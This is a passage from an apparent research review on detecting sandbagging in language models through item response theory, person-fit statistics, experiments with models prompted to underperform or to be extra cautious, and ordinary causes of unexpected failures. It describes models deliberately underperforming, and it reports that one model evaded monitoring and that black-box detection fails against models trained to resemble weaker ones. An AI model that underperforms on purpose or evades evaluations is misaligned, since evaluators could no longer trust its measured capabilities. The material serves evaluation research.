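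*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments to separate the causes. If a model corrects itself when the evaluator repeats the relevant information just before the decision, it had probably lost track of that information. If the model succeeds when given an explicit way to ask for more information, it had probably failed to look for it. Both tests would also be useful for individual failures the evaluator can't explain.

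### How often models disagree with themselves

Two runs per item are enough to estimate error-incoherence for a whole benchmark, though not for individual items. With pass/fail scoring, if an item's failure probability is f, the chance that two runs disagree is 2f(1 − f), which is twice the variance. Dividing the benchmark's disagreement rate by twice its failure rate therefore gives its error-incoherence.

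Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found median disagreement rates of 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. If every result were a coin flip, the rate would be 50%. A model with a 20% failure rate and a 2.8% disagreement rate would have an error-incoherence of 7%. With a 40% failure rate and a 25% disagreement rate, its error-incoherence would be 31%, part of which would probably reflect TruthfulQA's scoring method.

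Evaluators should repeat items at the settings people actually use and keep the runs close together in time. At temperature zero, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a failure that would occur only by chance in ordinary use can recur on every run. One model's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling, which suggests that its provider had changed something in the meantime.

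### Humanity's First Exam

More recent evidence on stable failures comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). These Google researchers wrote 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four closely related versions, and the researchers ran every task six times on each of 18 models.

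The five best models passed 96% to 98% of tasks on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to pass all four versions of a task four times each. Repetition alone explains little of this drop, because the same models passed 94% to 98% of individual tasks on all four tries. Most of the drop comes from requiring success on three more versions, any of which the model might fail.

The results also show how often a failure recurs. Dividing the chance of failing a task four times in a row by the chance of failing it once gives the probability that, after one failure, the next three runs will fail too:

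| Model | Fails a single try | Fails four tries in a row | Three repeats also fail after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

If each model were equally likely to fail every task, the last column would be about 3% at most. Failures are therefore far from random across runs, even for the weakest models. The stronger models' failures recur more often, although the trend is not smooth. This fits Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions.

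These stable failures usually occur on one version of a task. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three versions together produced only 11 failures. This suggests that the failures come from something about that version rather than from a motive in any one model. A baseline calibrated on other models would rate that version as hard, even though people find such tasks easy.

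Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains leading models' failures, because these models pass at least one of 16 attempts in nearly every family. This test is generous, since a model could meet it while always failing one version and always passing the other three. The failure rates are also higher than they would be on typical easy questions, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development.

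### Combining difficulty and stability

An evaluator can classify each failure by whether the difficulty baseline predicts it and whether it recurs. Deliberate underperformance is possible in all four resulting categories. The case for it is strongest when a model consistently fails items that the baseline predicts it will pass, because chance and limited ability are then least plausible. However, several ordinary causes produce the same result.

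| | Stable across runs | Unstable across runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected given difficulty** | The item is beyond the model's ability; similar models share the same misconception; the model deliberately fails only hard items | The item is close to the limit of the model's ability; the model is guessing; the model imitates a weaker one |
| **Unexpected given difficulty** | The answer key is wrong; the model's training has a gap; the wording or image misleads this model; the model deliberately fails chosen items | The model makes occasional slips; its answers fall near the scoring threshold; the provider changes the model between runs; the model deliberately fails items at random |

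## Evidence from experiments: models told or trained to underperform

When a model fails an easy item on every run, an evaluator usually can't be certain why. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the underperformance themselves, through instructions or training. They then know which results are genuine and can count how often a test classifies them correctly.

### Models told to be extra cautious

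Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z in this way on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where refusing counts as a pass. In each run, a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question) told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The researchers wrote a plain version of the prompt, one with a persona and one with an incentive. They also varied whether the caution applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

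They flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower. A tenth of the 171 ordinary models in the cohort score that low, so the false-positive rate was 10%. The test used the item values from the calibration, but no ordinary answers from the suspect model and no information about which runs were cautious. It flagged the following runs:

| Scope of the caution | Plain prompt | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
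|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only (targeted) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Trigger phrase only (triggered) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item (uniform) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The test also worked with fewer items. With 100 randomly chosen items and the plain prompt, it flagged all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform runs.

A made-up example shows why selective caution is easier to detect. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, with 40 at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5. A model with θ = 0 starts to refuse every item in one category of 20, which has the same mix of difficulties. It gains about ten passes, and its estimated ability rises by only about 0.26. But some of the new passes are on items with b = 2, which a model with that estimated ability has a 7% chance of passing. These unlikely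 passes lower its l_z to about −1.7 on average, well below the cut-off.

If the model instead became equally strict about every request, its estimated ability would rise and its l_z would stay near zero. The real runs followed this pattern fairly closely. Targeted and triggered caution raised estimated ability by 0.24 to 0.35, while uniform caution raised it by a median of 1.69 and a maximum of 3.94.

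The incentive prompt is an exception, since l_z flagged seven of its ten uniform runs. The models may have applied that prompt unevenly, refusing some requests much more often than before and others barely more often, but the flags alone don't show whether they did.

### Adding a record of past behaviour

An evaluator who knows the model's usual ability can easily detect the large rise under uniform caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' second check, which compares ability on 40 items with the model's past record, flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all 17 plain and persona runs that l_z had missed. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of the runs in every scope.

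A model counted as detected if either check flagged it, so the combined false-positive rate is at least the 10% for l_z alone. It is probably higher, because the second check will sometimes flag an ordinary model that l_z does not.

A record of individual answers can reveal more than a measure of ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers collected new answers from 16 model services on 500 items each and matched each service to the stored answers it agreed with most. This method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The two remaining services agreed more closely with each other than with their own earlier answers, so they probably ran the same model under two names. The researchers designed the method to detect one model replacing another and did not test it on the cautious runs.

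### Higher scores are not hidden capability

The cautious models in this experiment scored higher than usual because the benchmark rewards refusal. None was concealing a skill. The experiment is still relevant to safety, since a model that refuses harmful requests during a test and complies afterwards would get a misleadingly good result. But the experiment does not show how often l_z would detect a model that hides what it can do.

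The arithmetic gives some reason to expect similar results. In the 200-item example, a model that deliberately failed all 20 items in the category would also have an l_z of about −1.7, because the item difficulties are symmetrical around its ability. But tests of skill differ from tests of refusal. A model can refuse any harmful request with the same short reply, whereas it has to produce a wrong answer to fail a chemistry question. The person-fit results of Luo and colleagues also suggest that lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests give some honest weak models a very low l_z. An evaluator might then have to set a stricter cut-off to keep false positives at 10%, and would miss more deliberate failures.

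The models also had no reason to disguise their underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than scheming models that vary their answers to avoid detection. In their abstract, they claim only that IRT can detect "naive sandbagging".

The design also compared runs given an instruction about caution only with the ordinary cohort, not with runs given an unrelated instruction. An instruction to answer as a lawyer would, for example, might also make a model refuse some kinds of request more often than others, so it isn't clear how far l_z responds to evaluation-related caution in particular and how far to any unusual prompt.

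### Small models told to do badly

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, studied models told to underperform on knowledge tests, where a lower score does mean hiding ability. Cacioli ran three studies, all published in April 2026, and preregistered each one by publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The first, *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for scores below chance, as forced-choice tests for malingering do. It used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 500 each on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. It tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters.

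Cacioli told three models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and tested each on four subjects. None of the 12 scores counted as below chance, which required a score of about 6% or lower. The lowest was 15.6%, from Llama on the law questions.

Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction. Depending on the subject, they gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, so their scores are weak evidence of what deliberate failure looks like. Both models were able to avoid correct answers. When Cacioli asked them to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%.

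When Llama was told to underperform, its accuracy fell from 49% to 30% in economics and from 26% to 16% in law. It did this mainly by favouring certain letters, answering E or F on 58% of the questions regardless of which option was correct. As a result, on the physics questions whose correct answer was E, it was 33 percentage points more accurate than without that instruction.

Choosing by letter affects accuracy much like careless guessing, so it flattens the difficulty profile but can't reverse it or push the overall score far below chance. If a model chooses by letter on 60% of ten-option questions and answers the rest honestly, its chance of answering correctly falls from 95% to 44% on an easy question and from 20% to 14% on a hard one. An evaluator who saw only the profile might conclude that the model wasn't trying.

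By the same arithmetic, Llama seems to have chosen by letter on about two-thirds of the law questions, its weakest subject, and only a third of the psychology questions, its strongest. It may have kept its honest answer more often when one option seemed clearly right. If so, its deliberate failures would still follow difficulty to some extent.

### Moving the options

Llama might have favoured E and F because it was choosing by content, if the most tempting wrong answers happened to be at those positions. Cacioli tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) by rotating the ten options of every question, so that each option appeared under a new letter.

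When told to underperform, Llama chose E about as often after the rotation (50% of questions) as in the original order (51%). It scored 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when answering honestly.

However, the main preregistered test, which looked at individual questions, gave an ambiguous result. Cacioli had predicted that if Llama was choosing by position, it would repeat the same letter on more than half of the questions. It did so on 37%. On another 20% it chose the same content under its new letter, and on the remaining 43% it did neither, mostly moving between E, F and G. When Cacioli repeated the test, sampling answers randomly instead of taking the model's most likely one, the individual answers became less stable, but E and F remained the most common letters.

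Rotating the options changed Llama's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points when it answered honestly, but when it was told to underperform, its chance of answering a question correctly depended heavily on the position of the correct answer. Comparing accuracy by position would therefore let an evaluator detect this kind of underperformance without estimating difficulty. It would not detect a model that chose its wrong answers by their content.

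The evidence for the letter preference comes from one compliant model, Llama, since Qwen and Phi again mostly ignored the instruction. Llama answered E on 32% of the questions in the first study and on 51% of the same questions in the second, so details of the set-up probably affect the strength of the preference. Cacioli cautions that larger models may underperform in other ways.

### A correlation with the model's own answers

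Cacioli's third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), deals most directly with difficulty. It tested Llama-3-8B and the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B on the same 2,000 questions under six different instructions. For each instruction, Cacioli calculated the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model answered it correctly, which should be clearly negative for an ordinary model.

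The correlations ranged from −0.57 or −0.58, under a vague adversarial instruction, to about zero. The near-zero correlations may not show that some instructions make models fail regardless of difficulty, because Cacioli measured difficulty by the same model's own honest answer, collected once per question. Each question therefore counted as either easy, if the model had answered it correctly, or hard, if it had not.

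Because both variables have only two values, the correlations and accuracy figures in the study are enough to work out how many of its earlier successes the model kept. For Llama-3-8B, they imply the following pass rates:

| Instruction | Correlation | Questions it had passed honestly | Questions it had failed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague adversarial instruction | −0.57 | 63% | 9% |
| Underperform deliberately | −0.37 | 41% | 10% |
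| Imitate a less capable model | −0.18 | 22% | 9% |
| Choose the least likely option | −0.17 | 25% | 12% |
| Invert the answer | −0.12 | 19% | 10% |
| Identify the likely answer, then avoid it | +0.07 | 7% | 12% |

The last column stays close to the 10% expected from chance. Nearly all the variation comes from the middle column, so the correlation mostly measures the overlap with the model's earlier successes. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with pass rates between 9% and 13% on the questions it had failed when answering honestly.

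This measure can't distinguish two kinds of underperformance that a difficulty baseline should. Suppose one model deliberately fails a random 40% of the questions it could pass, and another deliberately fails the hardest 40%. If they perform equally on the other questions, both have the same correlation with their own honest answers. But only the second would resemble a weaker model on a scale with finer grades of difficulty. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need question difficulties estimated from other models' results.

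Cacioli also recalculated the correlations using the average of the two models' honest answers, and none changed by more than 0.031. This check helps a little, but it relies on one answer from each of two closely related models.

The measure works better for Cacioli's own purpose, which was to find out whether the models were still responding to the content of the questions. A model that still passes 41% of the questions it passed before, but only 10% of the others, is evidently responding to content. Even when Llama-3-8B was told to underperform deliberately and gave the same letter on half of the questions, it did much better on those it had passed before.

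When told to identify the likely answer and then avoid it, Llama-3-8B answered "I" on 99.9% of the questions. It gave the same letter when Cacioli asked for an answer in the usual format without showing it a question. Cacioli had predicted that the two-step instruction would make the models engage with the content, perhaps with some return to favouring one letter. The instruction was probably too complicated for a model of this size, so the model gave a default answer. A model that could not read the questions at all would have produced the same profile, and no measure of difficulty could distinguish the two.

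### An artificially weakened model and a naturally weaker one

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, used difficulties estimated from a group of models. They took a model with 4 billion parameters, artificially lowered its score on multiple-choice reasoning questions, and compared it with a smaller model that was naturally weaker. Overall accuracy was almost equal, at 75% for the first and 73% for the second. The difficulty profiles were not:

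| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 95% | 62% | −0.52 |
| Same model, score artificially lowered | 78% | 80% | 41% | −0.35 |
| Naturally weaker model | 83% | 87% | 15% | −0.60 |

The artificially weakened model had the flatter profile. It started failing some easy questions that the naturally weaker model passed, but still passed many hard ones that the naturally weaker model failed. Gan and colleagues calculated that if the original model had lost the same amount of accuracy at random, the correlation would be −0.27. The artificially weakened model's correlation was closer to that figure than to the naturally weaker model's.

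The difference on hard questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages match 24 passes out of 58 for the artificially weakened model and 17 out of 112 for the weaker model, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Most of the difference between the profiles comes from these unexpected passes, so an evaluator who reviewed only the failures would miss the clearest sign that something was wrong.

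However, the way Gan and colleagues estimated difficulty probably exaggerates the contrast. They calibrated on only six models, each at two temperature settings, and treated these as 12 test-takers. They used the results only to sort questions into three broad groups, which is reasonable for so small a cohort. But the naturally weaker model was one of the six and, judging by the models' accuracy, produced about a quarter of the calibration failures. Questions it failed were therefore more likely to count as hard, which makes its own profile steeper. The artificially weakened model did not affect the difficulty estimates. Re-estimating difficulty without the naturally weaker model would give a fairer comparison.

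The result is also limited to four-option multiple-choice questions. When the models had to call software tools, the artificially weakened model's profile was much closer to the naturally weaker model's. A flat profile may therefore be a useful warning sign, but a profile with the normal slope doesn't show that a low score is genuine.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports on the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 auditing games. Black-box detection, which relies only on a model's outputs, could fail against models trained to resemble weaker ones. This result is consistent with the logistic formula.

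### What developers and evaluators do in practice

Developers now check new models for sandbagging before release, but their published methods don't adjust for difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a typical check. The two are versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic took 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from tests of hacking ability, then had another model rate each one for signs of sandbagging.

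No transcript received more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One received more than 2 out of 10 for strange behaviour in general, because the model had made a badly formatted tool call and then produced gibberish. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. It also found none when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

This kind of review can find a model that discusses failing on purpose or abandons a task for no clear reason. It is less suited to finding an improbable pattern of failures, because a wrong answer to an easy question may look like an ordinary mistake in its own transcript and seem suspicious only when compared with the harder questions the model passed. The review also depends on visible signs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could underperform strategically without detection when testers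 pushed it to evade monitoring.

Anthropic does use IRT in the same system card, but to combine results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. It estimates the index's uncertainty by refitting the IRT model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Because the analysis treats each benchmark as a single item, it does not show which questions a model should have answered correctly.

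A similar comparison would be possible between benchmarks. The fitted model implies an expected score on each one, and a score far below it would need an explanation, especially on a test of dangerous capabilities. In a mild example from the system card, Mythos 5.1 had a slightly higher index than Claude Opus 5 but did slightly worse on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose real problems in Anthropic's systems. The two indices are too close for this to be surprising, and Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 did worse because it tended to run somewhat shorter investigations.

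Outside evaluators could also make this comparison if they had enough data. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR used them, along with a questionnaire, an interview and three tests of its own, to judge how far the model could automate AI research. The findings Anthropic published from this work do not include a comparison of the model's failures with the expected difficulty of the tasks.

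No 2026 system card or evaluator's report appears to apply a difficulty-adjusted test for sandbagging to an unmodified model, although developers may run such tests without publishing them. Luo and colleagues calculated person fit for ordinary models, but in a study of medical knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend that leading laboratories and evaluators adopt IRT for auditing safety benchmarks. Developers already have much of the data, since they record a result for every question they ask. They would also need results on the same questions from a varied group of other models, including competitors' models.

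## Ordinary causes of failures that difficulty does not predict

A developer who ran a difficulty-adjusted test on an ordinary model would almost certainly find some results that difficulty does not predict. Benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, test several skills at once and leak into training data, and scoring software makes mistakes. Any of these problems can make a capable model appear to fail easy questions for no reason.

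### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key to an easy question is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will be marked wrong, so strong models can fail the question more often than weak ones. Suppose a four-option question has difficulty b = −1 and discrimination a = 1.5, but the key names one of the wrong options. Suppose also that models' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. A model with ability θ = 2 chooses the correct option 99% of the time, so it matches the key only about 0.4% of the time. A model with θ = −2 makes many more mistakes, so it matches the key about 27% of the time.

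*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) used this signature to search nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. It averaged each question's correlations with all the others. These should be positive if the benchmark measures one ability, because models that pass one question then tend to pass the others. Reviewers, most of them experts in the subject, checked the 50 most suspicious questions on each benchmark. On the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. In one Thai exam question, the correct option had changed from "seven" to "three", probably because text-recognition software misread one Thai numeral as the other, similar-looking one.

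Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a more specific test. They used a four-parameter formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the floor for lucky guesses, and d is a ceiling, the chance that even an extremely able model matches the key. They fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the curve falls towards zero as ability rises. If the d = 0 version fits better, more able models are less likely to match the key, and the item is suspect.

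They applied this test to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, four of which ask which of several responses is better. Leaving aside items with no clear right answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. A much simpler measure, the number of the ten best models that disagreed with the key, reached 91.5% in its own top 200. Of the 874 items the test flagged in all, 81% had a wrong key or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

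The 95% precision figure partly measures how well strong models agree with each other. Land and Bikel could not review every item by hand, so they had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. An item with a correct key can produce the same signature if strong models converge on a tempting wrong answer while weak models guess, or if a group of strong models all fail it on purpose. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, and the most direct check is for someone who knows the subject to solve it without seeing the key.

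Wrong answer keys are common enough to distort failure counts. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's answers are wrong. In the earlier example, a model with θ = 1 should fail nine or ten of 200 easy items. If the same share of those items, 13, had wrong keys, the model would be marked wrong on about 22, roughly four standard deviations above the expected number.

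The fit may rate a mislabelled item as hard, as it may an item with any other fault that much of the calibration cohort shares. A strong model's failure then looks normal, and the weak models that pass the item look odd. If the evaluator instead took the difficulties from human judgement or from a cohort of weak models, the strong model looks suspicious.

Weaker models also fairly often do better on a question than stronger ones for other reasons. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters systematically beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems, or 7.7%.

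### Several abilities in one score

A model that is strong in one subject and weak in another can look aberrant on a scale that assumes a single ability. Suppose a test has 50 mathematics and 50 history questions. Each subject has ten questions at each of five difficulties, all with a = 1.5. A specialist model has an ability of 1.5 in mathematics and −1.5 in history. It passes about half the test, so its estimated ability on a single scale is 0. Its expected pass rates are:

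| Difficulty | Mathematics | History | Both together | Predicted for θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99% | 68% | 84% | 95% |
| −1 | 98% | 32% | 65% | 82% |
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 2% | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | 32% | 1% | 16% | 5% |

The combined profile is too flat, with too many failures on easy questions and too many passes on hard ones. The specialist's l_z would average about −4.4, even though its answers fit the item response model perfectly within each subject. Estimating a separate ability for each subject removes the misfit, but it would not help if the AI were failing easy questions at random in both subjects.

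Safety benchmarks show a strong version of this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of their eight benchmarks and then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They interpreted the three as:

- refusal strictness, which raises scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard;
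- truthfulness, measured by TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer;
- contextual harm, measured by AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Some statistical criteria favored two factors and others favored three, but all of them rejected a single factor. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01. On a combined scale, a strict but untruthful model would pass hard refusal items and fail easy truthfulness items without behaving strategically.

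The boundaries between abilities do not always follow the names of benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the Allen Institute for AI, uses multidimensional IRT, in which each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the usual formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + k)))

where k sets how easy the item is overall. Ai2 fitted its model to results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The method recovered two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, without being told which benchmarks measured which. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that usually counts as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A model that fails BBQ questions may simply have lost track of who did what in the story. Within HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics were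 much less related to safety than the other requests.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The simpler method leaves out both difficulty and the second ability, so the comparison does not show how much the second ability adds. Comparing predictions based on one ability with predictions based on two, using the same items, would be a better test.

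Some divisions between subjects have little effect on l_z. Paquin and Jain analysed 1,000 models on all 14,042 MMLU questions and found a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects. With a correlation that high, a model's two abilities typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would lower l_z by only about 0.04 in the 100-question example.

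Models with similar total scores can differ much more on narrow skills. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Phi model with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. Their totals differed by only 14 out of 5,761 questions, but on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other was wrong. The Phi model scored 92% on adjective order, compared with 56% for the DeepSeek model. On recognising geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 22% and the DeepSeek model 56%.

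Too little training data on a topic could cause gaps like these, although the scores alone can't confirm it. Evaluators can check this by writing new questions on the weak topic and asking them in several formats, including as part of an ordinary conversation. A gap in knowledge should appear in every format.

### Contamination

Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Memorising hard questions inflates a model's ability estimate, so its ordinary failures on easier questions look suspicious.

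The earlier 200-item test has 40 items at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a model with θ = 0 has memorised 20 of the 40 hardest items, its estimated ability rises to 0.5. A model with that ability should fail about five of the 80 easiest items, but this one fails about nine, the same number as it would have failed without memorisation. Its l_z averages about −6.8, mostly because of the unexpected passes on hard items. The model that Gan and colleagues artificially weakened also had too many failures on easy questions and too many passes on hard ones, so this profile alone doesn't distinguish memorisation from artificial weakening.

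Rewording the questions should separate memorisation from deliberate failure. Passes that come from memorisation should become rarer when the wording changes, whereas a model that fails easy questions on purpose has no reason to lose its passes on hard ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses published results from 47 public models to compare, item by item, answers to 3,691 original questions from four benchmarks with answers to paraphrases of the same questions.

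The comparison between original questions and paraphrases was also tested on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Training on the original test questions raised accuracy on them by 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a model not trained on them. Two models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. The method detected 62% to 75% of the models trained on the original questions, depending on the training settings.

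Subtracting the clean model's gap was essential. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the most plausible ending to a description, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording had made the questions harder. An evaluator who saw a model's score drop on a few reworded questions could easily mistake this for memorisation, so other models need to answer the reworded questions too.

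Among the public models, Xiao and Cheng found little contamination that favoured one model over the others. Only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark stood out against both the paraphrases and newly written questions. The largest advantage was that of Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 16 points when measured against the paraphrases but only 6 against the new questions. These models date from around 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method also can't detect contamination that all models share, and it misses models trained on paraphrases, although the newly written questions exposed those.

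A model can also memorise enough questions to distort its pattern of answers without the method detecting it. On GSM8K, the smallest effect that Xiao and Cheng could reliably detect was 4.3 points, or about 28 of 659 questions. Memorising 20 of the hardest questions would fall below that threshold, but on a test of that length with the mix of difficulties above, it would still give the model an l_z of about −4.

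Contamination can affect easy questions too. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that easy questions are more likely to recur online because they tend to be shorter and follow a template. Memorising them would make a profile steeper rather than flatter. The paper therefore recommends matching questions on difficulty before estimating how much contamination has inflated a score.

Wrong answer keys provide another check, because knowing the subject would not lead a model to them. Land and Bikel flagged keys as wrong in tests of response quality. They found that one reward model, which scores other models' responses during training, agreed with 78% of these keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. They consider contamination a plausible explanation, but the reward model may also have been over-tuned to these benchmarks.

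Zhou and colleagues treat an unusually high guessing floor as a warning of contamination, since even weak models pass the item. This is weaker evidence because they estimated the floors from only 12 models, and a multiple-choice question with one obviously right option would also have a high floor.

### Errors in collecting and scoring answers

Sometimes a model gives the right answer and the scoring program rejects it. Truong and colleagues found a GSM8K question where the program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". On other questions it did not recognise "15.0" as "15", or "3 PM" as "15:00". The program took the last number in each response as the answer, so a model that finished by restating part of the question could also fail. These errors depend on a model's writing style, and even a strong model may consistently write in a style the program rejects. Reading the raw answers to the failed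 easy questions and scoring them by hand corrects these errors.

A model that reasons at length may also reach its output limit before it answers. This usually affects hard questions most, and so looks like limited ability, but a model that writes a lot about everything can run out of space on easy questions too. The service that runs the model normally records why each response stopped, so an evaluator can count the truncated ones and rerun them with a higher limit. Questions can also lose text. Truong and colleagues found requests in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, that were cut off partway through, and MMLU questions that had lost their correct option when someone reduced five options to four.

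Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. In the earlier chemistry example, a model passed 28 of 40 questions instead of the expected 36. If it had refused eight questions and answered the other 32 with its usual 90% accuracy, it would have passed about 29. Refusals are visible, unlike deliberately wrong answers, so an evaluator should count them separately and calculate accuracy on the questions the model tried to answer.

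How a benchmark treats refusals can reverse the meaning of its scores. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. In Ai2's version, a model gets credit for refusing or for not knowing the answer, so deliberate underperformance would raise its score. Scores on this version had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning.

When another language model judges the answers, its mistakes become part of the data. One AIR-Bench request uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for an offensive character. Truong and colleagues found that models which misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better scores. Refusal can't be guessed like a multiple-choice answer, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge may explain why a guessing floor improved the fit on HarmBench. A second judge or a human can rescore the surprising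 answers, but should also rescore a random sample of unsurprising ones, because correcting only the failures that look odd would remove real misfit along with the errors.

### Preferences for particular answers

Some models favour one answer whatever the question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues studied 1,348 models on BBH, which includes a task called Web of Lies with 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT passed all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The records contain only passes and failures, but each of these two models almost certainly gave one answer to every question. Each scored about 50%, and difficulty had no effect on which questions it passed.

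To find such patterns, the researchers extended the Rasch model with a map. Each model and each item has a position on the map, and the log-odds of a pass fall with the distance between them:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability + easiness − distance

Items end up close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on them. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, the "Yes" items and the "No" items formed almost completely separate groups. Adjusting for models' preferences for particular answers changed some rankings by hundreds of places. The Phi model mentioned earlier fell from 396th to 814th, while the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

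In a separate experiment with 18 models, the grouping by correct answer was stronger when the researchers scored each option's letter than when they scored its text, even with identical prompts. But most choices did not simply follow a letter. When the researchers changed the letters and left the options in place, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19%.

Comparing accuracy across correct answer letters and reordering the options, as Cacioli did, would expose a preference for particular letters. Such a preference does not prove that the failure is ordinary, since Cacioli's Llama model defaulted to certain letters when told to underperform. The key evidence is whether the preference appears in every condition or only in some.

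### Items that fail together

Questions that share a passage, a template or a source can all fail for one reason. They then provide less evidence than their number suggests. If questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the variance of the total score increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

The shortfall of eight passes in the chemistry example was 4.2 standard deviations, assuming all 40 questions were independent. If the questions came in ten groups of four, and those in each group always passed or failed together, the variance would be four times as large and the standard deviation would double. The same shortfall would then be only 2.1 standard deviations.

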